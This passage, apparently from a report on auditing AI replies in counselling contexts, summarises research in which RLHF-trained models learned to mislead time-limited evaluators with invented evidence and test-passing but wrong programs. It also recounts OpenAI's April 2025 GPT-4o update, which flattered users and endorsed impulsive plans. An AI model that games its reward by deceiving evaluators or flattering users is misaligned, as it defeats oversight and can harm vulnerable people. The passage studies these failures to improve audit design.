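The sample size calculation assumed a fixed detection rate, but training can lower that rate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using two tasks that have correct answers. One policy answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote short programs. People had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program.

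Training made the policies more convincing but barely more accurate. Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, and they accepted wrong ones much more often:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

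The evaluators used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original policy's (558 seconds versus 540), so they were not careless. The trained policy invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

If the same loss occurred in an audit, its detection rate would fall from 59% to about 35%. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 2% of conversations, experts would then need to review 428 conversations instead of 253, which would take 36 expert hours instead of 21. Audits may need more conversations as training progresses.

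How far this applies to clinicians is uncertain. The evaluators were mostly teachers, writers and students working under time pressure, and neither task involved wellbeing. Psychologists reading a counselling reply don't have to search a long passage for evidence, but they also have no answer key, and a reply that sounds attentive may be harder to fault than a wrong program.

How much a policy misleads human evaluators probably depends on the source of its reward. Wen and colleagues based their rewards on human judgements or on the way people check programs, so a policy that exploited the reward also learned to exploit people. When they used the correct answers as the reward instead, the policy misled evaluators far less. A policy rewarded by a grader trained on psychologists' preferences may therefore learn to exploit weaknesses that psychologist auditors share. Adding auditors from other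 professions, or users themselves, could help.

A method that reads a model's internal activations had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the policies in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Faults that a developer plants in an audit may likewise be easier to spot than those a policy has learned, so the detection rate measured with planted faults is probably too high.

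### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

An audit fails if experts notice a problem but can't change the decision. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

In a post-mortem that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

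This case differs from the experiments with model graders because part of the reward came directly from users, but the audit's failure is still instructive. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured flattery. The favourable user trial counted as evidence for the release, but users' approval was also part of the reward, so the trial was not independent of the model's training. The testers' impressions were more independent, but they carried less weight because they were vague and unquantified.

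The testers had not named flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A blind comparison might have made their unease measurable, for instance by having them count how often the old and new models endorsed a user's bad plan. A few dozen conversations would have been enough to detect a large difference.

A decision rule fixed in advance would also have required OpenAI to explain the testers' concern before releasing the model, rather than weigh a few testers' feelings against several good metrics. The company later adopted a similar policy, promising that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user trials looked good and nobody could yet measure the problem precisely.
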